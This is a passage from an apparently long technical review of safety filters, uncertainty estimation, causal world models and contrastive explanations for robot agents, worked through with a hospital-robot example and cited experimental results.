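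Their system, UNISafe, adds a measure of uncertainty:

1. It trains an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn the same predictions from different random starting points.
2. It measures how much their predictions of the next latent state disagree. It subtracts the randomness that each network itself predicts, because otherwise a coin toss would look like a gap in the data.
3. It sets a threshold from held-out recordings, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it.
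4. It counts any state above the threshold as a failure and then works out which states make failure unavoidable.

If $\ell(z)$ is the original safety margin of latent state $z$, $u$ is the disagreement, $\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor, the new margin is

$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

The margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or the networks disagree too much. The filter therefore steers the robot away from unfamiliar states while it can still avoid them.

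Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the basic latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. It also completed the task slightly more often with UNISafe than with the basic filter (72% against 68%), even though UNISafe overrode 38% of its actions and the basic filter overrode 7%. Without the subtraction in the second step, failures fell to 18%, but the arm completed the task only 54% of the time. On a real robot, the researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled a Jenga tower, and fewer ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the basic filter.

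The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee, but it only limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit how many dangerous predictions slip through, and those can slip through whenever all the networks make the same mistake. If $K$ networks give estimates $\hat{p}_k$ of a probability $p$, and $\bar{p}$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\hat{p}_k - p)^2 = (\bar{p} - p)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\hat{p}_k - \bar{p})^2$$

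The left side is the average squared error. The last term, the disagreement, is the only part an engineer can calculate without knowing the truth. If every network has trained only on completed deliveries, each one will estimate the chance of falling in the wet corridor as about 0. Their disagreement is then also about 0, although the true probability is 0.2. Adding more networks doesn't help, because they would learn from the same recordings.

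Disagreement can also fade during a rollout while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from states where an ensemble of five networks disagreed strongly. The disagreement soon dropped to the level seen in familiar states, even though the predicted body positions were far from those the simulator produced for the same actions.

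The likely cause is that rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space that were common in training. A rollout that began with the hospital robot skidding could turn into one of the robot driving normally, and the networks' predictions would agree. The drift also made the models overestimate reward, probably because their training data contained a lot of successful behaviour. Berger and colleagues identified the drift by inspecting plots, so they call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. They contrast it with the behaviour of a model that predicts physical positions directly. That model's rollouts from unfamiliar states became visibly unstable, and its uncertainty stayed high.

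### Correcting the filter from observed errors

An agent can also compare its world model's predictions with what happens next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show why this is useful with a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery patch that increased the car's speed by half. UNISafe's networks had all learned the ordinary speed, so they agreed with one another as much inside the patch as outside it, and the uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

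Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety threshold when its value function is inconsistent with its own later estimates. It crashed too, because the value function had learned from the same wrong model and was consistent with it.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares predictions with observations at every step:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image.
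2. It adds this error to a list and uses a high percentile of the list as a radius.
3. It predicts the result of the proposed action and searches for the most dangerous latent state within that radius of the prediction.
4. If the safety value of that worst case is too low, the safety policy takes over.

Suppose the hospital robot needs 2 metres to stop, and the model predicts that its next move will leave it 2.2 metres from the stairs. An ordinary filter would let it continue. If recent predictions have been wrong by 0.3 metres, the move might leave it only 1.9 metres away, so the corrected filter would brake. In the experiment, the prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the patch, and the filter steered the car away in time.

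The filter also adjusts the percentile, using adaptive conformal inference. Cao and Bansal aimed for one error in five to exceed the radius, so the filter starts with the 80th percentile. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by 4 points and each error inside lowers it by 1, so the percentile settles only when about one error in five falls outside the radius. A fixed cap on the radius stops the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing physical. When the robot has little recent data, the filter uses the cap as its radius and is at its most cautious.

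They then simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When they disrupted the model by delaying its observations or changing the length of its time steps, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures in these tests, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar.

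Cao and Bansal used a real robot arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws with four filters, in 480 runs altogether. All four rescued many ordinary throws that would have missed. When the arm jerked the tomato out, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued most of the throws. When the observations arrived ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. The correction took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other methods but within the 67 milliseconds available.

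This method can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it would not prevent a fall that was the first thing the model mispredicted. Its theorem is also weak, because it limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius and does not directly limit accidents. With the settings from the tomato experiment, the limit is about 53% of the steps in a 200-step run, and it holds with only 75% confidence. The experimental results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

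### Avoiding uncertainty can increase collisions

Model-based reinforcement learning methods commonly subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the planner's score, on the assumption that uncertain plans are risky. In the ICML 2026 workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested this on a simulated robot that used LiDAR to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner and the world model stayed the same, and only the penalty changed. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

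| Weight of the penalty | Ensemble disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Shortest LiDAR distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The learned predictor was a small network trained on past collisions. Penalising plans it rated dangerous nearly halved the collision rate, and penalising plans that brought the robot close to an obstacle almost eliminated collisions. Penalising disagreement increased collisions from 52 to 68. Part of that increase could be chance, but there was no sign that the penalty helped.

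Wang attributes the result to ensemble disagreement and collision risk being high in different places. Disagreement is high where training data is sparse or the LiDAR picture is ambiguous, which may be in open space. Collisions happen at the edges of obstacles, whether or not the model predicts those areas well. In this arena, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only 0.11. A planner that avoids uncertainty therefore steers towards predictable places, some of which are narrow gaps between obstacles.

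A more accurate model didn't solve the problem either. Planning results were statistically equivalent across three world models whose prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two.

The LiDAR distances along a future path are themselves predictions, so Wang is a little misleading in presenting the successful penalties as feedback from the world instead of the model's own signals. The experiment better supports the conclusion that a designer should use the model to predict the hazard rather than rely on the model's confidence. This approach also requires someone to know which sensor reading indicates the hazard. LiDAR measures how close an obstacle is, but it might not detect a wet floor.

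These results seem to contradict those of Seo and colleagues, whose filter, UNISafe, prevented failures by avoiding disagreement. One difference is that UNISafe also used labelled failures and acted only when disagreement passed a threshold. Wang also limits the claim to partially observed environments with sudden harms such as collisions, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the agent can see everything. The practical advice is to measure on held-out data how well a warning signal predicts the actual harm before relying on it.

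### Hazards missing from the latent state

None of these corrections works if the encoder discards the hazard. Suppose a trolley blocks the corridor and the robot's encoder leaves it out. The blocked corridor then has the same latent state as the clear one, so any filter that takes only the latent state and the action as input must make the same decision in both, however well it is trained. Cao and Bansal's error signal would also miss the trolley, at least until the robot hit it, because neither the predicted latent state nor the inferred one would contain it.

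Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy showed in 2025 that latent safety filters fail when the latent state lacks safety-relevant information, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026). If designers set such a filter to let very few hazards through, it has to block the safe actions it can't distinguish from them.

Mootz and colleagues measure what share of safe actions a filter must refuse in order to stop the hazardous ones. They divide latent states and actions into groups of similar ones, called cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all ten to stop the hazard. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that are in a cell with at least one hazard. They prove that this is also the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse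 while blocking every recorded hazard.

They then compared three places to use the safety labels in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The system receives the ball's position and speed directly, but a block that appears in a random place is visible only in the camera images. An action counts as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

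In the first design, the researchers trained a classifier on the planner's latent state and left the world model unchanged. In the second, they added the labels to the world model's training, and in the third, they trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. They used the same planner each time and set every filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Where the safety labels go | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
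|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter and had far fewer contacts. The other two filters blocked so many actions that the ball got stuck in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal. They had fewer wall contacts than the separate encoder, probably because the ball was so often stationary. The difference was also small: nine wall contacts in 150 episodes with the separate encoder, one or two with the classifier and none with the jointly trained model.

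To check whether the block was the cause, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state got none of the pairs right, the jointly trained model got 10% right, and the separate encoder got 86% right. All three encoders received images that showed the block, so the planner's encoder had discarded it.

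This encoder was trained to predict the next latent state and infer which action the agent had taken. Neither task requires much information about a block that the ball rarely touches. Unlike Dreamer, the encoder was not trained to reconstruct the image, so a Dreamer-style model might have kept more information about the block. The comparison covers one environment and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the joint version only once, with a fixed weight on its safety labels, and a higher weight might have worked better.

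A separate encoder lets designers add safety information without changing the planner or its predictions. It can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but not information that the camera didn't capture. It also learns from labels alone, so it isn't trained to represent hazards that nobody labelled.

### What calibration can guarantee

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards because Mootz and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal calibration. This method gives a guarantee even if the world model and the classifier are poor. The classifier assigns each action a danger score, and the designer does the following:

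1. Collect $n$ hazardous actions that played no part in training, and calculate their scores.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.
3. Refuse every action that scores at or above the threshold.

With 598 hazards and a miss rate of 2%, $\delta(n+1)$ is 11.98, so the threshold is the 11th lowest score. A new hazard is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 2%. A poor classifier can also satisfy the guarantee, but it will usually refuse many more safe actions than a good one.

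The method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded hazards for a miss rate of $\delta$, which is 49 for a rate of 2% and 999 for a rate of one in a thousand. Recording that many is easy in a simulator but not in a hospital.

The argument also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new hazard and the recorded ones were equally likely to come in any order. This is true if they are independent draws from the same source. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and leave the extension to planners, which choose their actions deliberately, for future work. Training a policy with the filter in place could break the assumption more seriously, because the policy might learn to propose hazardous actions that the filter misses. Cao and Bansal mention a related problem, which is that a filter's interventions can put the robot in situations missing from the calibration data.

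Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all hazards. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It still met its 2% target because walls caused most of the other hazards, and the filter could detect those. The guarantee also applies to only one hazardous proposal at a time. If a planner proposes 50 hazardous actions and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

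## What can a causal model answer that a predictive model cannot?

Suppose the hospital robot falls in the wet corridor, and an engineer wants to know whether it would have stayed upright on different wheels. A world model with perfectly accurate transition probabilities may still be unable to answer this. A model that learned from trips other people planned may also misestimate how often the corridor makes the robot fall. Both problems involve causal questions, which researchers usually classify using a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

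### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes three levels.

| Level | Activity | Hospital question | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | seeing | The robot took the corridor. How likely is it to have fallen? | $P(\text{fall} \mid \text{corridor})$ |
| Intervention | doing | If we send the robot down the corridor, how likely is it to fall? | $P(\text{fall} \mid do(\text{corridor}))$ |
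| Counterfactual | imagining | The robot fell on its soft wheels. Would it have fallen on its hard ones? | $P(\text{fall}_{\text{hard}} \mid \text{soft}, \text{fall})$ |

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not true. Pearl's example of an association is that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. A shop can learn this from its sales records, but the records alone don't show what would happen if it doubled its prices. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the level of association, and bandit algorithms, which learn by trying actions, at the level of intervention.

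A transition function describes the results of actions, so it belongs at the level of intervention. Whether a learned model reaches that level depends on who chose the actions in its training data. If the agent chose them using only information that the model also receives, no hidden factor can have influenced both the action and its result. The robot is then as likely to fall after choosing to enter the corridor as after someone makes it enter. When people choose the actions, they often have information that the model doesn't receive, so the two probabilities can differ.

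### When the log hides a common cause

Suppose the robot's world model learns from a log of 1,000 days on which a porter chose the route. On 200 of those days, the corridor had a puddle that always topples the robot. The porter could see the puddle, but the log doesn't record it.

| | Days | Corridor trips | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| No puddle | 800 | 480 | 0 |
| What the log contains | 1,000 | 500 | 20 |

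A model fitted to the log predicts a fall on 4% of corridor trips, which is correct for the trips that the porter approves. A safety rule with a 5% limit would therefore allow the corridor, but a robot that took it every day would fall on 20% of its trips.

The puddle is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) express the problem as a difference in weights. If $u$ is the condition of the floor, then

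$$P(\text{fall} \mid \text{corridor}) = \sum_u P(\text{fall} \mid \text{corridor}, u)\,P(u \mid \text{corridor}) = 1 \times 0.04 + 0 \times 0.96$$

$$P(\text{fall} \mid do(\text{corridor})) = \sum_u P(\text{fall} \mid \text{corridor}, u)\,P(u) = 1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8$$

The observed rate weights each floor condition by how common it was on the days the porter chose the corridor, whereas the effect of sending the robot depends on how common each condition is across all days. If the log recorded the puddle, an engineer could calculate that effect using a correction called back-door adjustment. Without that record, a longer log would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

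Confounding can also make a good action look bad. In da Costa Cunha and colleagues' example, doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. These patients do worse whatever treatment they get, so aggressive treatment correlates with poor results in the records even if it helps.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) varied the strength of confounding in a controlled test. From the weakest confounding to the strongest, a sequence model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the correct causal structure stayed near 0.040. The gap also grew with longer rollouts. In a separate test, it shrank by about half when the observed variables gave better clues to the hidden cause. A camera that showed part of the puddle would give the hospital's model such a clue.

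### Two sets of wheels

Now suppose engineers have removed the confounding by testing the robot themselves. They find that it falls in one out of five corridor crossings, whether it uses soft or hard wheels. Today it fell while using soft wheels. Would it have fallen with hard ones?

The answer depends on why the robot falls. A puddle, present on one day in five, might topple it on either set of wheels. Or each set might have its own problem, such as grit that jams only the hard wheels, and the two problems might occur independently. The table gives the probability of each combination of results, although a real crossing shows the result for only one set.

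| On soft wheels | On hard wheels | Shared puddle | Independent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | falls | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| falls | stays upright | 0 | 0.16 |
| stays upright | falls | 0 | 0.16 |
| stays upright | stays upright | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Both explanations give a 0.2 chance of falling on each set of wheels, so their transition tables are identical. The probability that the robot would have fallen on the hard wheels is 0.20/0.20 = 1 if a shared puddle was the cause, 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 if the causes were independent, and 0 if the two problems never occurred on the same day. The transition probabilities are therefore compatible with any answer from 0 to 1, and observing more crossings would not narrow that range.

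A structural causal model can answer the question because its equations specify which chance factors the two outcomes share. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the chance factors. After a fall in the shared-puddle case, the puddle was certainly there.
2. Change the action from soft wheels to hard wheels.
3. Calculate the new outcome, keeping the updated chance factors.

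A rollout from a Dreamer-style model skips the first step. If an engineer restarts the rollout from the moment before the crossing and switches the wheels, the model samples new random events and predicts a fall 20% of the time, whichever explanation is true.

This is why Nayebi concludes that counterfactuals require a model to specify the underlying noise and how different actions share it, as well as the transition probabilities. The exception is an environment where the current state and action completely determine the next state. In the shared-puddle case, designers could make the environment deterministic by adding the puddle to the state. The robot would then fall on either set whenever the state included a puddle.

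### What an agent must know to adapt to new environments

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent with one goal whose environment changes in many ways. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as drying the floor or moving an object a metre to the left. The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability.

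Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays below $\delta$ under all these changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility, the score it tries to maximise. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit weak causal links. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

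According to the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the intuition is that an agent can keep its utility high through disturbances only if it knows how the direct causes of its utility work. It must then know the causes of those causes, and so on.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts each day whether the corridor will be wet or dry and scores 1 if it is right. An auditor wants to know whether mopping affects the floor. The probabilities below come from an abstract example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

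1. The auditor informs the agent that cleaners will mop every day. The floor is then wet with probability 0.7, so the agent forecasts "wet".
2. The auditor adds that someone will dry the floor on a certain share of days, chosen at random, and raises this share until the agent switches to "dry".
3. The agent switches when the two forecasts are equally likely to be right. If this happens when 5/7 of days remain undisturbed, then $\tfrac{5}{7}p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the chance $p$ that mopping leaves the floor wet is 0.7.
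4. The auditor repeats the test with no mopping, this time adding days on which someone wets the floor. The chance of a wet floor comes out at 0.1, so mopping makes a difference.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that influences its utility. This is the most restrictive assumption. It suits a forecaster or an image classifier, but excludes most robots and most of reinforcement learning.
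- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much causal knowledge.
- No single decision is best in every version of the environment.
- The variables include all common causes, each has finitely many values, and the auditor knows the utility function.

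There are also rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered a causal graph and a joint distribution from the agent's decisions and measured how the errors depended on the agent's regret. These test problems were far smaller than those in a hospital.

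The theorem also implies that if an agent's data are equally consistent with $X$ causing $Y$ and $Y$ causing $X$, no training method can guarantee that the agent will adapt to changes in both. Richens and Everitt therefore warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean the model can be learned from a given set of data.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

The most restrictive assumption is that an agent's actions don't affect its environment, and the hospital robot violates it every time it moves. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that the conclusion still holds without this assumption. To handle a sequence of decisions, the algorithm in their workshop paper uses two consecutive time steps. It treats the earlier action as another variable in the environment and tests how the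 agent chooses the later action. From this it can recover the causal links within and between time steps, and hence the transition function.

The workshop version requires an optimal agent, not just one with low regret. The auditor also has to know in advance what the agent observes and how its action affects other variables within the same time step, but not how it affects them in the next one. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 yes-or-no variables, one term in the running time contains $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

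The environment's dynamics must also stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an agent that waters a farm. On two consecutive days in the rainy season, the soil is already saturated, so the algorithm would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture. That conclusion would be wrong in the dry season.

An agent often has to work out what has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe a delivery rover that moves from a mild city to a place with different friction and visibility. They treat the change as an unknown intervention, and the rover updates its beliefs about both the change and the current state. They prove that this approach preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods depend on.

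Observations may never reveal exactly what changed. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads three quarters of the time. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both changes produce the same proportion of heads, but they imply different things about how a particular toss would have landed without the change.

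### Why a new building is harder than a new goal

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to new environments. Richens and colleagues explain this with two variables from the same moment. In the hospital, these could be a warning sign in the corridor and a wet floor, which always appear together. To plan for any goal in this building, whether finding signs or avoiding wet floors, the robot only needs a transition function that predicts the pair correctly.

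The transition function does not determine whether wet floors cause signs or signs cause wet floors. The difference matters when the hospital removes all its signs. If wet floors cause signs, the floor will be wet as often as before. If signs cause wet floors, the floor will always be dry, and a robot that had learned this would drive straight into the corridor. People can rule out the idea that signs cause wet floors because they know what signs are for, but that knowledge isn't in the transition probabilities. Timing sometimes helps, because if the sign appears one step after the floor gets wet, the transition function contains the order of events.

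Experiments suggest that a causal graph helps a world model only under some conditions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph, using matched training data. The graph limited the spread of errors when the models observed only part of the environment, and it helped when the layout changed. When the models could observe everything, it had no direct effect on their errors in unfamiliar conditions.

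An agent may also have the correct causal graph and fail to use it. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, agents with the correct graph completed 45% of tasks on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Highlighting the current goal raised this to 75%, with no change to the graph.

### Harm, intent and responsibility

Causal models also let researchers define concepts that a reward or a list of outcomes can't express. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If $U$ is the utility of the actual outcome and $U_{\text{default}}$ is the utility that the default action would have produced in the same case, then

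$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U) \mid \text{what happened}\right]$$

The maximum ensures that cases in which the action helped can't cancel out cases in which it hurt.

Suppose crossing upright has a utility of 1 and falling has a utility of 0. The robot uses soft wheels instead of the default hard wheels, and both have an expected utility of 0.8. If a shared puddle causes the falls, choosing soft wheels does no harm, because the robot would also have fallen on hard wheels. If falls on the two types of wheel have independent causes, each fall has an expected harm of 0.8, because hard wheels would have kept the robot upright 80% of the time. This averages 0.16 per crossing. A penalty for falling would be the same in both cases, since the robot falls equally often.

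The result also depends on the default. If the default were a route on which the robot always arrived upright, every fall would count as a harm of 1 under either explanation. Someone has to choose the default, since it can't be determined from the data.

To identify intent, Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), test whether an agent would still have a reason for its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose a robot pushes a trolley out of its way, and the trolley ends up blocking a fire door. The robot would have no reason to push if its way were sure to be clear, so it intended to clear the way. It would still push if the fire door were sure to be blocked, so blocking the door was a side effect.

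Responsibility is hard to assign when any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. If two cleaners each leave a puddle that can topple the robot, removing only one puddle would not have prevented the fall, so neither cleaner is responsible under a test that removes one cause at a time. Chockler and Halpern (2004) count how many other facts would have to change before a given cause made the difference. If the number is $k$, the degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Here, the other puddle would have to be removed, so $k = 1$ and each cleaner's responsibility is 1/2.

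### Predicting an agent from its record

People without access to an agent's causal model might try to predict its behaviour from what it has done before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this can fail even for a competent agent. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

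Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The figures below follow from their equations.

| Patients | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Other patients (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| All patients | 40% | 60% |

Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure. It won't necessarily choose treatment 1, which always worked for earlier patients with healthy blood pressure, because those patients may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned,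 and so can't predict its choice.

The observer can still calculate limits on each treatment's success rate. From the record, the observer knows how the treatments work for the 40% whose blood pressure was already healthy, but not how they would work for the other 60% once the drug had taken effect. Treatment 1 must therefore succeed for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If blood pressure had already been healthy in 95% of patients, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 95–100% and 47.5–52.5%, and the AI would be certain to choose treatment 1. Prediction is therefore easier when the new condition was already common in the old environment.

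This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which assumes an observer can see the agent's decisions under every local intervention, not just in one environment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent considers its own decisions harmful or fair. They see this as a reason to design or infer world models directly.

### Assumptions that data cannot check

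The main objection to causal models is that they depend on structural assumptions that the available data can't confirm. The porter's log fits a corridor with no puddle just as well as one with a hidden puddle, and the crossing records fit both explanations of the falls. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that some researchers doubt that methods that need a causal model are practical. They reply that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned such a model, and that people can extract it.

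This reply is incomplete for harm because, as Nayebi points out, the 2024 theorem recovers knowledge of interventions, but the definition of harm requires counterfactuals. A causal Bayesian network can give the correct chance of the robot falling on each set of wheels without showing whether it would have fallen on the same days with either set.

Experiments can check assumptions about interventions. If the hospital sent the robot down the corridor on randomly chosen days, it would discover the 20% fall rate, but the experiment would cause some falls. Learning causal structure from raw sensor readings is harder. According to *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, it is intractable in practice when the readings are correlated and the number of interventions is limited.

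No experiment can put one robot through the same crossing on both sets of wheels. The hospital could send two robots across together, one on each set, and see whether they tended to fall on the same days. But to apply the result to the original accident, the hospital would have to assume that the two robots met the same conditions.

Another reply is to calculate bounds instead of a single answer. Bellot and colleagues trace this approach to Robins, Manski and Pearl. In the porter's log, the robot took the corridor on half of the days and fell on 4% of them. On the other days, the chance of a fall could have been anything from 0 to 100%, so a robot sent every day would fall between 2% and 52% of the time. This range includes the true 20% and is wide enough to show that the hospital should not rely on the 4%. For the wheels, the bounds are uninformative because they run from 0 to 1. They would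 be tighter if falls were more common. For example, if the hard wheels failed in 90% of crossings, a robot that fell on the soft wheels would have had at least a 50% chance of falling on the hard ones.

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. The corridor's overall fall risk would exceed the hospital's 5% limit if the risk on the days the porter avoided it were above 6%. That is only slightly higher than the 4% in the log, so the log would be unsafe to use if the porter were even modestly good at spotting bad days.

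For the wheels, let $s$ be the probability that the shared-puddle explanation is correct and $1-s$ the probability that the causes are independent. The chance that the robot would have fallen on the hard wheels is then $0.2 + 0.8s$, which is above one half when $s$ is greater than 0.375. To decide whether the wheels probably made a difference, the engineer only needs to know whether $s$ is above or below 0.375.

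## How can a world model explain an agent's decision?

A nurse asks why the hospital robot is taking the long way round instead of the corridor. A safety rule excludes any route with more than a 5% chance of a fall. To answer her, an engineer can run the world model forward along both routes. The robot falls in about 20 of 100 rollouts of the corridor and in none of the long way, which takes three more steps. The engineer can tell her that the corridor is shorter but that the robot would have had about a one-in-five chance of falling there.

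If the hospital had instead put a penalty of 6 for each fall into the reward, the robot's value function would hold only two numbers, 5 for the long way and 4.8 for the corridor. Vamplew and colleagues criticised agents with a single objective for offering such limited explanations.

The nurse asked about a specific alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that every why-question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". A contrastive explanation compares the agent's choice with such an alternative.

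### Comparing two rollouts

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, worked out a procedure for this:

1. Learn a transition model alongside the agent, unless the engineers already have one.
2. Train classifiers to translate states and outcomes into terms a user would recognise, such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap".
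3. Turn the user's alternative into a policy. The method adds a bonus to the actions the user named, large enough to outweigh the agent's own choice. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the new policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour.
4. Run both policies through the model and report how their consequences differ.

The procedure can go wrong if it follows only the most probable next state at each step, an option van der Waa and colleagues describe. The robot crosses the corridor without falling 80% of the time, so the most probable trajectory contains no fall and the detour looks pointless. The engineer needs many rollouts or the full distribution of outcomes.

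The explanation also has to include the consequences unique to each route. If it lists only those unique to the agent's own route, the nurse will hear about three extra steps and nothing about falling. Even a complete comparison describes only what was likely to happen. Whether the robot would have fallen on that particular trip, had it taken the alternative, is a counterfactual question, which generally requires a structural causal model.

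### Chains of causes

A rollout shows the order of events but not which variables caused them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) identify those variables with an action influence model, a structural causal model in which each causal link belongs to a particular action. They drew one by hand for an agent that played a reduced version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with four actions and nine variables. They then used regression to learn the strength of each link from the agent's recorded experience.

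If a user asks why the agent built supply depots, the algorithm follows the links from that action to the reward. More depots allow a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. In a long chain, the algorithm reports only the first and last links. If the user asks why the agent didn't build barracks instead, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the current values of the variables, including one supply depot.
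2. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the published example, these include three supply depots.
3. It traces the chains for both actions and removes whatever they have in common.
4. It reports the difference. The agent has one depot where it would need three, and it wants more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

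These chains end at the reward, so they omit anything that doesn't affect it, such as a fire door that the robot has blocked without lowering its reward.

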